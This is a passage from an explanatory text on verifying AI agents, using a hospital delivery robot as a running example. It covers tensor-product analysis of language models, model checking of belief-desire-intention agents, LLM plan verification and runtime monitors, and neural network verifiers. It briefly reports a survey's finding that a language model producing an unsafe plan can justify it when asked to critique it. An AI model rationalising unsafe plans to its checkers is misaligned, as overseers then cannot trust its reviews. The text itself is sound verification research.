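The two methods differ less in the assurances they offer than their difference in readability might suggest. Chiatti and colleagues rate the rule learners higher, but neither method guarantees that a predicted fact is true. A rule that held for 45 of the 50 doors in the graph is a generalisation, so a robot that reasons validly from it will still go to some locked doors. The advantage of the rule is that a nurse can read it and object that ward 5 no longer has visiting hours.

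Chiatti and colleagues recommend checking predictions from both families against the ontology afterwards and deleting any that violate it. This check would catch "door3, connects, Tuesday", because Tuesday isn't a place. It would miss "door4, lockState, unlocked" if someone had locked door 4, because the ontology allows doors to be unlocked. Chiatti and colleagues describe their treatment as only qualitative, so their comparison is the judgement of specialists and doesn't include figures for how much switching methods would help.

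### The binding problem

Going from vectors back to symbols, the inspector first has to recover who does what to whom. Suppose a network represented "door3 connects ward5" by adding up a vector for each word. Addition ignores order, so

door3 + connects + ward5 = ward5 + connects + door3

and the fact would have the same vector as its reverse. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem: a network has to tie each item to its place in a structure as well as register that the item is there.

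In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a solution, the tensor product representation. He called the items fillers and their places roles, and gave each filler and role a vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, the method multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which produces a table written f ⊗ r. It then adds the tables for all the pairs.

To keep the example small, leave out "connects", which is the same in both sentences, and take

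- door3 = (2, 1) and ward5 = (0, 3)
- subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1)

Then door3 ⊗ subject has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), while ward5 ⊗ object has rows (0, 0) and (3, −3). Their sum is

(2, 2)
(4, −2)

For the reversed fact, ward5 ⊗ subject plus door3 ⊗ object gives rows (2, −2) and (4, 2), so the two facts now differ.

Unbinding recovers a filler from the sum. For the subject, multiplying each row by the subject vector and adding the products gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the subject vector, gives (2, 1), which is door3. The same procedure with the object vector gives (0, 3), which is ward5. This procedure recovers the fillers exactly because the two role vectors are perpendicular. Exact recovery is possible as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others, and approximate recovery is often possible even when one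 is.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Some researchers have designed neural networks to use tensor products. Standard language models aren't built that way, but training might lead them to something equivalent. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test this with a method called DISCOVER, which Smolensky helped to develop. It has four steps:

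1. Choose the fillers, usually the words or letters in the input, and a scheme that assigns a role to each.
2. Fit a formula, W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b, to the network's own vectors. The fitting finds a vector for each filler and role, together with a table W and a vector b that stretch, rotate and shift the result into the network's format.
3. Put the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own, and count how often the final answer is still correct.
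4. Intervene by subtracting the formula's term for one filler and role and adding the term for another, then check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

DISCOVER's formula has to pass a harder test than a probe does, because it must reproduce enough of a vector for the rest of the network to run on it, while a probe only has to find one piece of information in the vector.

McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, which made 21 possible roles, the formula's vectors gave a correct answer at least 99.98% of the time in all ten training runs. The formula did badly when every letter had the same role, which made it ignore order. Having more roles wasn't enough either, since a scheme with 729 roles based on each letter's neighbours did worse than the one with 21.

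They then studied seven open language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, using the vector that each computes for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list. They trained a separate decoder network to reconstruct the preceding words from that vector, and then gave the decoder the formula's version instead. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction remained perfect in every model. For lists of three to five nouns, it was about as accurate as with the real vectors. These tests show what a new decoder can do with the vectors, but not whether the language models themselves use the same structure.

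McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by replacing its vectors for every variable part of the input in all 25 layers. The tests covered six tasks in four domains and took over 3,000 hours of processor time. With roles designed for each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", accuracy stayed close to the original model's on all six tasks. The largest average gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

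A good fit can be misleading, because a flexible formula could store an unrelated vector for each combination, such as "3 as first number". McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with a network they had built to use a random vector for each combination. The formula fitted the combinations it had seen but failed completely on new ones. So they refitted the formula for GPT-OSS with some combinations left out, then tested it on the ones left out.

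| Domain | Task | GPT-OSS's own accuracy | Formula's accuracy with two new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculate 7 + −6 × 3 | over 96% | 43% |
| Logic | Choose the conclusion of a syllogism | 76% | 94% |
| Code | Predict a short program's output | over 96% | 100% |
| Language | Make a sentence passive | 94% | 100% |
| Language | Change past tense to present | over 96% | 100% |
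| Language | Turn a statement into a question | over 96% | 100% |

The two columns of figures aren't directly comparable because most of the tests in the last column used a narrower range of inputs. The figures in the last column also come from examples used to tune the fitting. A formula that identified the two leftover items but assigned them to positions at random would score 50%. Arithmetic scored below that, and it was also the only task without a clear advantage over guessing in the final tests. The results on the other five tasks are good evidence that GPT-OSS combines fillers and roles systematically, which Jerry Fodor thought a mind must do.

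The interventions add evidence that GPT-OSS uses this structure. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the term for 3 with the term for 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time, and moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

Edits that changed a word usually worked even when the researchers altered only that word's vectors. Edits that changed a word's role worked much less well unless they also altered the vectors of later words. An inspector therefore can't expect to find "door3 is the subject" in one place.

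### From symbolic vectors to symbolic reasoning

The experiments support the claim that GPT-OSS's vectors for certain inputs are organised much like symbolic structures and that its answers depend on this organisation. They do not show that the model reasons with symbols.

The analyst supplies much of the structure. For a sentence, a hand-written program first identifies which noun is the subject and which adjective describes it, then passes these roles to the formula. GPT-OSS has to compute the roles itself, and DISCOVER doesn't explain how. The chosen roles may also be richer than the network's. If a network encodes only positions from the left, a formula that uses positions from both ends can still reproduce it perfectly by leaving the extra information unused. McCoy and colleagues accept this, since they aimed to show that some formula of this family fits, not which one the network uses.

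They also checked whether GPT-OSS might be tracking word order where they had assumed grammar. They took pairs of edits that moved an adjective between the same two word positions but different grammatical roles, and applied each edit to the other's sentence. If GPT-OSS represented only grammar, the swapped edits should always have failed. With prepositional phrases, they failed almost every time. With relative clauses, one kind of swapped edit still succeeded 61% of the time, although the matching edits nearly always worked. The representation clearly depends on grammar, but it seems to depend on position too, and the label "adjective modifying the object" describes it only roughly.

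The formula also contains no reasoning. In the arithmetic task, each of its terms depends on a single number and that number's role. No term depends on both 3 and −4, so the formula can't multiply them. GPT-OSS's weights do the multiplication when the model produces its answer. The experiment shows that the weights can work from a symbolic version of the input, but not that they follow the rules of arithmetic step by step.

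About 300 of the 3,100 edits didn't have the intended effect, given a 90.3% success rate over 100 trials of each type. McCoy and colleagues take such results to support "limitivism", Smolensky's view that networks approach symbolic systems without quite becoming them. It lies between the view that networks make symbols unnecessary and the view that successful networks simply implement a symbolic system. Their most striking evidence comes from the full-stop vectors for complex sentences. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's real vectors and 96% from the formula's. They infer that the real vectors contain a noisy version of a structure that the formula expresses exactly. If so, a proof about the formula would apply to a less noisy system than the one on the robot.

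A given network may not fit such a formula at all. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, the best scheme they tried reproduced one type of network only 87.1% of the time. A simple program could solve all of their tasks perfectly, and the inputs divided neatly into words, letters or numbers. A corridor seen through the robot's camera doesn't divide this neatly, and much of what language models do well has no known set of rules.

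Even if a formula fits perfectly, it shows the inspector only that the network has represented the structure of what it read, not whether the network believes it. For example, "Door 3 connects to ward 5" and "It is false that door 3 connects to ward 5" make opposite claims, but both contain door 3 as a subject and ward 5 as an object.

### What a proof would need

A builder can construct a network for which the translation is exact. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, start from a network of four units that suits the robot's problem. Let A stand for "door 3 is unlocked", B for "door 4 is unlocked" and C for "ward 5 is reachable", and let H be a hidden unit with no meaning of its own. Each unit is either 0 or 1. At every update, all four change at once:

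- A becomes 1.
- B becomes 0.
- H becomes 1 if A or B was 1, and otherwise 0.
- C becomes whatever H was.

The network encodes the fact A and the rules "C if A" and "C if B". Suppose it starts in the wrong state, with (A, B, H, C) = (0, 1, 0, 1). The first update gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and the second gives (1, 0, 1, 1), where it stays. This stable state contains only what the program can derive, which is that door 3 is unlocked (A) and ward 5 is therefore reachable (C).

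Odense and d'Avila Garcez generalise this into what they call a semantic encoding. It assigns a logical meaning to each state of a network so that the states the network settles into, taken together, correspond to the models of the original set of statements. Many existing methods for putting logic into networks fit this definition.

In the small network, the translation covers the steps as well as the result. Write N for one update of the network, T for one application of all the rules, and meaning(x) for the truth values of A, B and C in state x. Then

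meaning(N(N(x))) = T(meaning(x))

for every state x. There are only 16 states, so anyone can check this by hand. Whatever someone proves about repeated applications of the rules therefore holds for the network too, at every second update.

The meaning assigned to 0 still matters. The robot has no evidence about door 4, yet B settles at 0. That final state is correct if 0 means only "not derived", but if 0 means "false", it represents door 4 as not unlocked, which the robot's facts don't entail. The arithmetic is the same under both readings, and a proof that assumes the wrong one would be about a different belief.

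For a trained network, a translation would have to supply the same parts, namely a meaning for every state the proof covers, including states that no test has produced, and an inference step to match each stage of the network's computation. DISCOVER provides the first for certain kinds of input and doesn't attempt the second. If the match is only approximate, the proof also needs a limit on the error that holds in every case. For example, the robot's two-number layer sets its speed at 0.2 times the first number plus 0.1 times the second. If a formula always came within 0.3 of each number, the speed it implied could be wrong by at most 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09 metres per second. A proof that the formula never implies a speed above 0.8 would then show that the network never exceeds 0.89. DISCOVER instead minimises the average squared error over its training examples, which can be small even if the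 error is large on a single image that makes the robot drive too fast down a corridor.

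## Verifying an agent that reasons with symbols

Unlike a trained network, a symbolic agent has states with a defined meaning and defined steps of inference, because its builder supplies both when writing the program. This makes it possible to check every situation the program can get into, a technique known as model checking. It has four steps:

1. Write the agent's beliefs, goals and plans in a language with a defined meaning.
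2. State the required property in logic.
3. Have a program explore every state that the agent and its surroundings can reach.
4. If the property fails, read the counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the failure.

### Sixteen states for two doors

Suppose that doors 3 and 4 are each locked or unlocked, and that the delivery robot believes each is one or the other. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations of lock states and beliefs. (If the robot could also have no belief about a lock, there would be 36.) When the robot has a delivery for ward 5, it goes to door 3 if it believes door 3 is unlocked. Otherwise, it goes to door 4 if it believes door 4 is unlocked. If it believes both are locked, it waits.

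The builder wants to prove that the robot never sets out for a ward it believes unreachable, and that it never arrives at a locked door. Temporal logic has a symbol □ for "at every moment from now on", and belief logic has a symbol B for "the agent believes". With A for "the agent does", the two properties are

□ (A go(ward5) → B reachable(ward5))
□ ¬(at(D) ∧ locked(D)), for D = door3 and D = door4

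The first property is about the robot's beliefs and actions. The second contains no B, so it is about the hospital. If the trip takes no time, the 16 states work out as follows:

| Belief about door 3 | Belief about door 4 | Action | Meets a locked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlocked | unlocked | goes to door 3 | in 2 of 4 states |
| unlocked | locked | goes to door 3 | in 2 of 4 states |
| locked | unlocked | goes to door 4 | in 2 of 4 states |
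| locked | locked | waits | never |

The first property holds in all 16 states. The robot sets out in 12 of them, and in each it believes that at least one door is unlocked, from which its rule derives `reachable(ward5)`. The second property fails in six states, and the model checker prints a way to reach one of them:

1. Door 3 is unlocked, and the robot believes that it is.
2. The porter locks door 3. The robot's belief does not change.
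3. The robot goes to door 3 and finds it locked.

The counterexample shows the builder that the rule is fine but the belief is stale, meaning it was once correct but no longer is. One repair is to fit electronic locks that update the robot's belief as they turn. Beliefs and locks then always match, so only four of the 16 states can occur and the second property holds.

But it holds only because the trip takes no time in this model. A more realistic model also records whether the robot is waiting, heading for door 3 or heading for door 4, which allows up to 48 combinations. The porter can now lock door 3 while the robot is on its way there, so the second property fails again, even though every belief the robot held was true.

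A robot that never moves would satisfy both properties. The builder therefore needs a third, that the robot eventually sets out if it has a delivery to make and believes the ward is reachable. With G for "the agent has the goal" and ◇ for "at some future moment", this is

□ ((G deliver(ward5) ∧ B reachable(ward5)) → ◇ A go(ward5))

### Programs made of beliefs, goals and plans

The robot is a small example of a belief-desire-intention agent. Its desires are its long-term objectives, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Several programming languages have these notions built in. In one of them, GWENDOLEN, the robot's first plan might read

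+!deliver(ward5) : { B unlocked(door3) } ← go(door3)

The part before the colon is the trigger, here the arrival of a new goal. The guard, in braces, must be true before the agent can use the plan. The part after the arrow is what the agent then does.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verified GWENDOLEN programs with AJPF, a model checker that explores every possible execution of the agent's own code. They proved that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. Each time the agent takes in information, the checker tries every combination of beliefs that the agent's sensors and messages could deliver, including physically impossible ones. They argue that nobody can prove what an autonomous system will bring about in the real world, because any model of the world rests on assumptions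 that are easy to overlook.

One of their agents controls the speed of a car and has the goal of driving at the speed limit. They proved

□ (A accelerate → B safe)

which means that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The checker covered even the case in which the driver seems to be braking and accelerating at once. The proof assumes that another part of the system calculates "safe" correctly. A different team had already proved, with a method suited to continuous motion, that the formula for the safe distance prevents collisions.

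Another agent steers a satellite into formation and switches fuel lines when a thruster fails. Its programmers had tested it in simulation and on physical hardware, but model checking still revealed missing plans, such as one for a thruster that breaks again after the agent has repaired it.

The satellite also shows how quickly the number of states and the verification time grow as more thrusters can fail. With no failures possible, AJPF explored 33 states in 10 seconds. When one thruster could fail, proving that the satellite would still reach its position took 2,890 states and over seven minutes. Dennis and colleagues could not extend that proof to all three thrusters in reasonable time, but they proved a weaker property for all three, that the satellite eventually believes either that it is in position or that a thruster is broken. This took 16,609 states and an hour and 19 minutes.

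Proving something about the world, rather than just about the agent's beliefs, takes further assumptions. Dennis and colleagues verified a rescue robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. They proved that if the robot never believes it has seen someone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that it will find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, since the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched. In the hospital example, the equivalent assumption is that nobody turns a lock while the robot is travelling. Because this assumption is written into the theorem, a manager can read it and judge whether it is true.

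*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to convoys in which automated vehicles follow one driven by a person. The researchers proved that a vehicle never starts changing lanes to join a convoy unless it believes the leader has agreed. The check took the model checker AJPF about 12 hours. They also built a simplified model of a leader and three followers that kept the timing but left out the beliefs. Another model checker, Uppaal, verified properties of this model in under three seconds, including that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

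AJPF checked the code that drives the vehicles, but only one vehicle at a time, while Uppaal checked the whole convoy using a model that the researchers had written by hand. When Kamali and colleagues added two procedures for handling delayed messages, AJPF could no longer verify any property. A later paper, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), reduces the work by splitting the system into parts, so that a change to one part doesn't require proving everything again.

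### The Remote Agent

The best-known case of model checking an agent involved NASA's Remote Agent, a program that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities without step-by-step commands from the ground. In May 1999 it took control of the probe Deep Space 1. Its Executive component kept a database of what was true on board, such as whether a camera was on, and a table of conditions that running tasks depended on. A monitoring process compared the two and interrupted any task whose condition had failed.

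Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of the Executive with the model checker SPIN. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and about one more week on the checking. SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states per model in 20 seconds or less. They found five errors this way, four of which came from processes interrupting each other at unexpected moments.

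One of the four errors was in the monitoring process. After each comparison, the process checked whether anything had changed and went to sleep if nothing had. If a change arrived between the check and the sleep, the process missed it, and tasks kept relying on a condition that no longer held. Havelund and colleagues suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

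The Remote Agent took over on a Monday morning and had achieved 70% of its objectives when it failed to carry out a command early on Tuesday. Two processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same kind of error, a gap between a check and a sleep. It was in a part of the Executive that programmers had written after the 1997 analysis, so SPIN had never examined that code. More than 300 hours of testing the whole system had not revealed the error, because it appears only if a signal arrives in the gap. The mission team found the cause within a day and completed the remaining objectives that Friday.

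The Ames group then tried to find the error without being told where it was. Some members read the code over a weekend and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled these lines, and the model checker found the deadlock. This is good evidence that model checking can find such errors, but it wasn't a blind test of the software alone, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997 and the readers had already narrowed the search to a small part of the program.

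The robot's 16-state model could hide the same fault, because it combines checking a belief and setting out into one step. Suppose the real program does them in two steps, and the robot believes door 4 is locked. After it checks its belief that door 3 is unlocked, a message arrives that door 3 is now locked, but the robot still sets out for a ward it now believes it can't reach. The model rules this out, and the proof about the model is still correct, but the model doesn't match the program.

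Havelund and colleagues had simplified their model by hand in the same way, without proving that the simplified model kept every error. All the errors they found were in the real code, so the method worked for finding errors, but it couldn't have shown that there were no others. AJPF avoids the need for a simplified model by running the program itself, which is one reason it took over an hour to explore fewer states than SPIN could explore in seconds.

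### Too many states to list

Every door added to the robot's model multiplies the number of combinations by four, so ten doors give about a million and twenty give more than a trillion. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main obstacle to model checking.

One remedy is to describe sets of states by formulas instead of listing their members. Let l3 mean that door 3 is locked and u3 that the robot believes it is unlocked. For two doors, the states in which the robot could be misled are those that satisfy

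(l3 ∧ u3) ∨ (l4 ∧ u4)

A binary decision diagram stores a formula like this as a flow chart. Each node tests whether one variable is true, each result leads to another node or to a final "true" or "false", and identical parts of the chart appear only once. *Logic Column 19* (2007) explains that if the variables are always tested in the same order, each formula has exactly one reduced diagram, so a checker can easily tell whether two formulas describe the same states.

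The order in which the diagram tests locks and beliefs can determine whether this works. For twenty doors, a diagram that tests all the locks before any of the beliefs must record which locks were locked, which takes at least 2²¹ nodes, about two million. If it tests each lock and then immediately the belief about it, 42 nodes are enough.

Compact descriptions become more important when agents reason about each other's knowledge. Before leaving the robot alone, a nurse might want to be sure it knows that door 4 is unlocked. In epistemic logic, Kᵢφ means "agent i knows φ". The usual models, called Kripke models, list every possible situation and which ones each agent considers possible. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) compares these lists with two compact alternatives.

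The first alternative consists of a set of variables, a law that restricts which combinations of their values can occur, and a list of the variables each agent observes. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every permitted state that agrees with the actual one on what the agent observes. Suppose the hospital always keeps at least one of doors 3 and 4 unlocked, and the robot can see only door 3. If door 3 is locked, the only permitted state has door 4 unlocked, so the robot knows this without seeing door 4. If door 3 is unlocked, door 4 could be locked or unlocked, so the robot doesn't know which. A more general version, which can represent false beliefs, uses a formula to specify which states the agent considers possible. Both versions store their formulas as decision diagrams.

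The second alternative is to describe what an agent considers possible with a short program, such as "set door 4 to locked or unlocked and change nothing else".

Behnke and colleagues prove that checking a statement about knowledge is PSPACE-complete for the first alternative, as was already known for the second. Problems in this class can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time. On a Kripke model, the time to check the same basic statements grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The model can be exponentially larger than the compact description, however, so this doesn't make it a better choice. Behnke and colleagues advise builders to write the compact description directly, because building the Kripke model first uses the memory that the compact description is meant to save.

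Choosing one compact form and planning to convert it later is also risky. Behnke and colleagues prove that some short programs turn into exponentially large decision diagrams, and they suspect that converting diagrams to programs can cause the same growth. Their proof keeps the order of the variables fixed, and its example is a formula like the one about the misled robot, which would have a small diagram under a better order. In existing benchmarks, decision diagrams outperform explicit lists. Benchmarks comparing all the methods were still to come when the paper appeared.

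### Agents built on language models

Suppose a language model reads the porter's messages and writes facts such as `unlocked(door3)` for the robot's symbolic program. The approach of Dennis and colleagues covers this setup if the language model can write only facts of the expected forms. The checker tries every combination of those facts, so it proves that the robot never sets out for a ward it believes is unreachable, whatever the language model writes. But if the language model misreads a message and writes `unlocked(door3)` when the door is locked, the robot will drive to the locked door without violating the proven property.

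More often, a language model also makes the plan and writes it in ordinary sentences, which have no formally defined meaning to check. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate such plans into a formal model and a goal in temporal logic, then used the model checker NuSMV to test whether the model met the goal. They compared NuSMV's verdicts with the known answers and with the language model's answers when asked directly whether the plan was valid.

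| Language model | Correct with model checking | No verdict | Correct when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 34.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

The second column leaves out the cases with no verdict, most of which came from translations that NuSMV couldn't read. If those cases count as failures, GPT-5 with model checking was right about 89% of the time. It took about three times as long as asking GPT-5 directly.

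Ramani and colleagues still prefer the formal route because a direct answer comes with no guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the translation, and some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. For example, if a translation omits the condition that a door must be unlocked, NuSMV will prove that the robot reaches ward 5 even if the real door is locked. On these figures, the formal route made the verdicts less accurate, so the case for it is that a person can inspect the translation and the counterexample.

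The plans were also short. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, found no study that had model-checked plans as long as those for realistic software tasks, which can involve hundreds of actions. It also casts doubt on using a language model as the verifier, because a model that produces an unsafe plan can justify it when asked to criticise it.

The survey rates runtime monitoring as the most mature approach. A monitor checks each action just before the agent carries it out, so it only has to deal with the current run, not all trillion states of a twenty-door hospital. The robot's monitor could refuse any command to go to ward 5 unless the fact base entails `reachable(ward5)`. This works even if a language model issued the command for reasons nobody can reconstruct. However, the builder learns of a fault only when the robot is about to act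 on it, possibly while carrying urgent medicines, and has to decide in advance what the robot should do after a refusal.

AgentGuard, a system the survey also describes, estimates risks during operation. It learns a probabilistic model of the agent from its behaviour and repeatedly checks whether the model satisfies numerical requirements, such as that the robot should meet a locked door on fewer than 5% of its trips. The hospital could learn from such an estimate that the robot's beliefs about locks are going out of date too often, which a monitor that consults only the fact base would miss.

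## Verifying an agent whose beliefs are vectors

Model checking visits an agent's states one at a time. That doesn't work for a neural network, because even the robot's two-number layer has far too many possible activations to list. A network verifier instead takes a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the region produces an output in the set.

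### A proof about two numbers

Suppose the robot's two numbers, x1 and x2, feed into a unit that decides how to treat the door:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − 0.5)

ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The robot treats the door as unlocked if y is above 0. For the unlocked door, with activation (1.6, 0.4), y is 1.2. For the locked door, y is −2.3 in bright light and 0 in dim light, so the robot classifies the door correctly in all three situations.

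Now suppose that noise in the camera can shift each number by up to 0.2. Then x1 is between 1.4 and 1.8, and x2 is between 0.2 and 0.6. The verifier pushes these intervals through the formula:

- x1 − x2 lies in [0.8, 1.6], which ReLU leaves unchanged.
- x2 − 0.5 lies in [−0.3, 0.1], which ReLU turns into [0, 0.1].
- y therefore lies in [0.8 − 0.1, 1.6 − 0] = [0.7, 1.6].

This proves that the robot treats the door as unlocked for every activation in the region, although there are infinitely many of them.

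If the noise can reach 0.6, the same steps put y in [−0.5, 2.4]. Interval bounds can be too wide, so this range alone doesn't show that anything goes wrong, but the point (1.0, 1.0) is in the region and gives y = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is a counterexample. For noise r between 0.1 and 0.6, the worst case is the corner where x1 is lowest and x2 is highest, and there y = 1.3 − 3r. So the robot is safe from this mistake as long as the noise stays below about 0.43.

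### Loose bounds and split cases

In a deeper network, the intervals become wider than they need to be. Suppose the next layer computes

z = y − 0.5 × ReLU(x1 − x2)

With noise of 0.2, y is at least 0.7 and ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1.6, so interval arithmetic gives z ≥ 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. But z is never below 0.3. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic combines the lowest value of y with the highest value of ReLU(x1 − x2), and no single input produces both. Each further layer widens these already loose ranges, until the bounds are useless.

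A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. ReLU(x1 − x2) is just x1 − x2 in this region, because the difference is always positive. The other unit is harder, since x2 − 0.5 can have either sign. The method encloses this unit between straight lines, and here the upper line is 0.25 × (x2 − 0.2). Substituting gives

z ≥ 0.5 × (x1 − x2) − 0.25 × (x2 − 0.2)

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 1.4 and x2 = 0.6, where it equals 0.3. The bound is exact in this example, but the straight lines usually leave some slack, which accumulates in a network with thousands of such units.

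Splitting the region fixes this. The second unit outputs 0 when x2 is at most 0.5 and x2 − 0.5 when x2 is at least 0.5. The formula is linear in each half, so no slack remains. A network with k undecided units could need 2ᵏ cases, so solvers use branch and bound, which splits only the cases that the bounds fail to settle. Given enough time, a complete verifier reaches a definite answer by splitting or an equivalent method, while an incomplete one may return "unknown".

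### The sizes that verifiers can handle

Developers of these tools compare them every year on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July 2026 round. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. One long-standing test poses 186 questions about 45 small networks, each with 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all of them with a limit of about two minutes per question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

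The competition's networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In 2025, five tools answered every question about a set of networks with up to 67 million weights. Those networks had only two inputs, and many of their weights were zero. Image classifiers with far fewer weights are harder because every pixel can vary.

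Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. For each of 10,000 images per classifier, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to determine whether slight pixel changes could alter the classifier's answer. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, and on 14% of the cases for the worst-affected classifier. The robustness also reduced accuracy. When each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 255, the classifiers were right on only about 57% of unaltered images and provably right on about 35%.

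Language models are much larger. Llama 3.3 70B, the open model from the role-playing experiment, has about 500 times as many weights as the largest network in the competition. Most language models use a design called the transformer. One of the competition's benchmarks included transformer image classifiers, but these had at most 76,000 weights, and Llama has roughly 900,000 times as many. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the benchmark's designers deliberately made these networks shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with another. Nobody can run a complete verifier on a whole language model of ordinary size, and no foreseeable increase in computing speed would close the gap by itself.

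Verifiers also have bugs. One benchmark in 2025 consisted of 50 false properties, each with a counterexample that the designers had hidden. Two of the tools wrongly reported 12 and 18 of these properties as proved. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, and its own tool found all 50 counterexamples. Rounding can also make a proof unreliable, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while computers round. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one type of hardware but not on another.

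### Regions without a meaning

Even a faster verifier can only check a property that someone can specify. The aircraft networks have five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, so an engineer can write a property in terms a pilot would understand. The delivery robot's builder wants to prove something like "if the robot believes the door is locked, it stops", but no agreed region of activations corresponds to that belief.

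Even the two-number layer allows more than one definition of a belief. The difference x1 − x2 matched the state of the lock in the earlier examples, so one inspector might define "believes the door is unlocked" as x1 − x2 > 0. Another might use y > 0, because the robot acts on y. At (1.0, 0.9) the difference is 0.1 and y is −0.3, so the first definition is met and the second is not. A verifier could check either definition, but it couldn't determine which one the inspectors should use.

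Language adds another difficulty because sentences are discrete, and most vectors near a sentence's embedding aren't the embedding of any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, consider a chatbot that must admit to being a machine whenever someone asks. People can ask in countless ways ("Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?"), so the developer wants a proof that covers questions nobody has collected yet. The developer could embed one question as a vector and prove that the network correctly classifies everything within some distance of it. But that proof may not cover the next question a user types, even though it covers infinitely many vectors. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap.

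They found that larger regions contain more new sentences but are harder to verify, much as the robot passed verification with noise of 0.2 and failed with 0.6. To improve on this, they generated rewordings of each question, from misspellings to paraphrases by a language model, and embedded them all. They then enclosed the vectors in a box, which they could rotate to fit more closely. These boxes were easier to verify than plain balls or cubes and better at capturing unseen sentences. The improvement came partly from their size and partly from their shape. Training the network on difficult points inside the boxes helped further.

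A version of this work became a competition benchmark with two small classifiers, one for questions about whether the chatbot is human and one for medical questions. Each takes an embedding of 30 numbers and has a single hidden layer of 128 units. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 boxes. It proved 433 (40%) and found counterexamples in the other 647, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist such failures.

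Neither number translates directly into a claim about sentences. A counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces, since a 30-dimensional box has over a billion corners and its builders fitted it to a limited set of rewordings. A proof can also mislead. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a user who says they like to chat to a human and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model reworded this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If the reworded question's vector falls inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the chatbot will wrongly treat it as asking that.

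The robot has the same problem with images. No one can write down the set of all possible photographs of a locked door, so verifiers use small changes to particular photographs. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark puts a second network in front of the controller to act as the camera. This network takes an aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and generates a view of a taxiway. The property can then refer to meaningful quantities, the position and heading, and in 2026 nine tools solved all 60 problems of this kind. But the proofs cover only views that the second network can generate, so they don't cover snow if the network never produces it.

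In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (June 2026) argue that the fundamental constraint on verifying robots and other embodied systems is the lack of meaningful abstractions. They say a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise, while pixels and activations are precise but have no readable meaning. They propose an intermediate layer of symbols, such as a graph of the objects in a scene and their relations, with a measure of uncertainty attached. The paper is a research agenda based on discussions at a conference and doesn't test the proposal. A symbolic layer would also bring back the difficulty of extracting the right symbols from ambiguous input.

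### What a probe can and can't supply

A probe might provide the missing definition. The inspector could define "the robot believes the door is unlocked" as "the probe's score is positive". A verifier can handle this definition easily because a linear probe is just one more layer.

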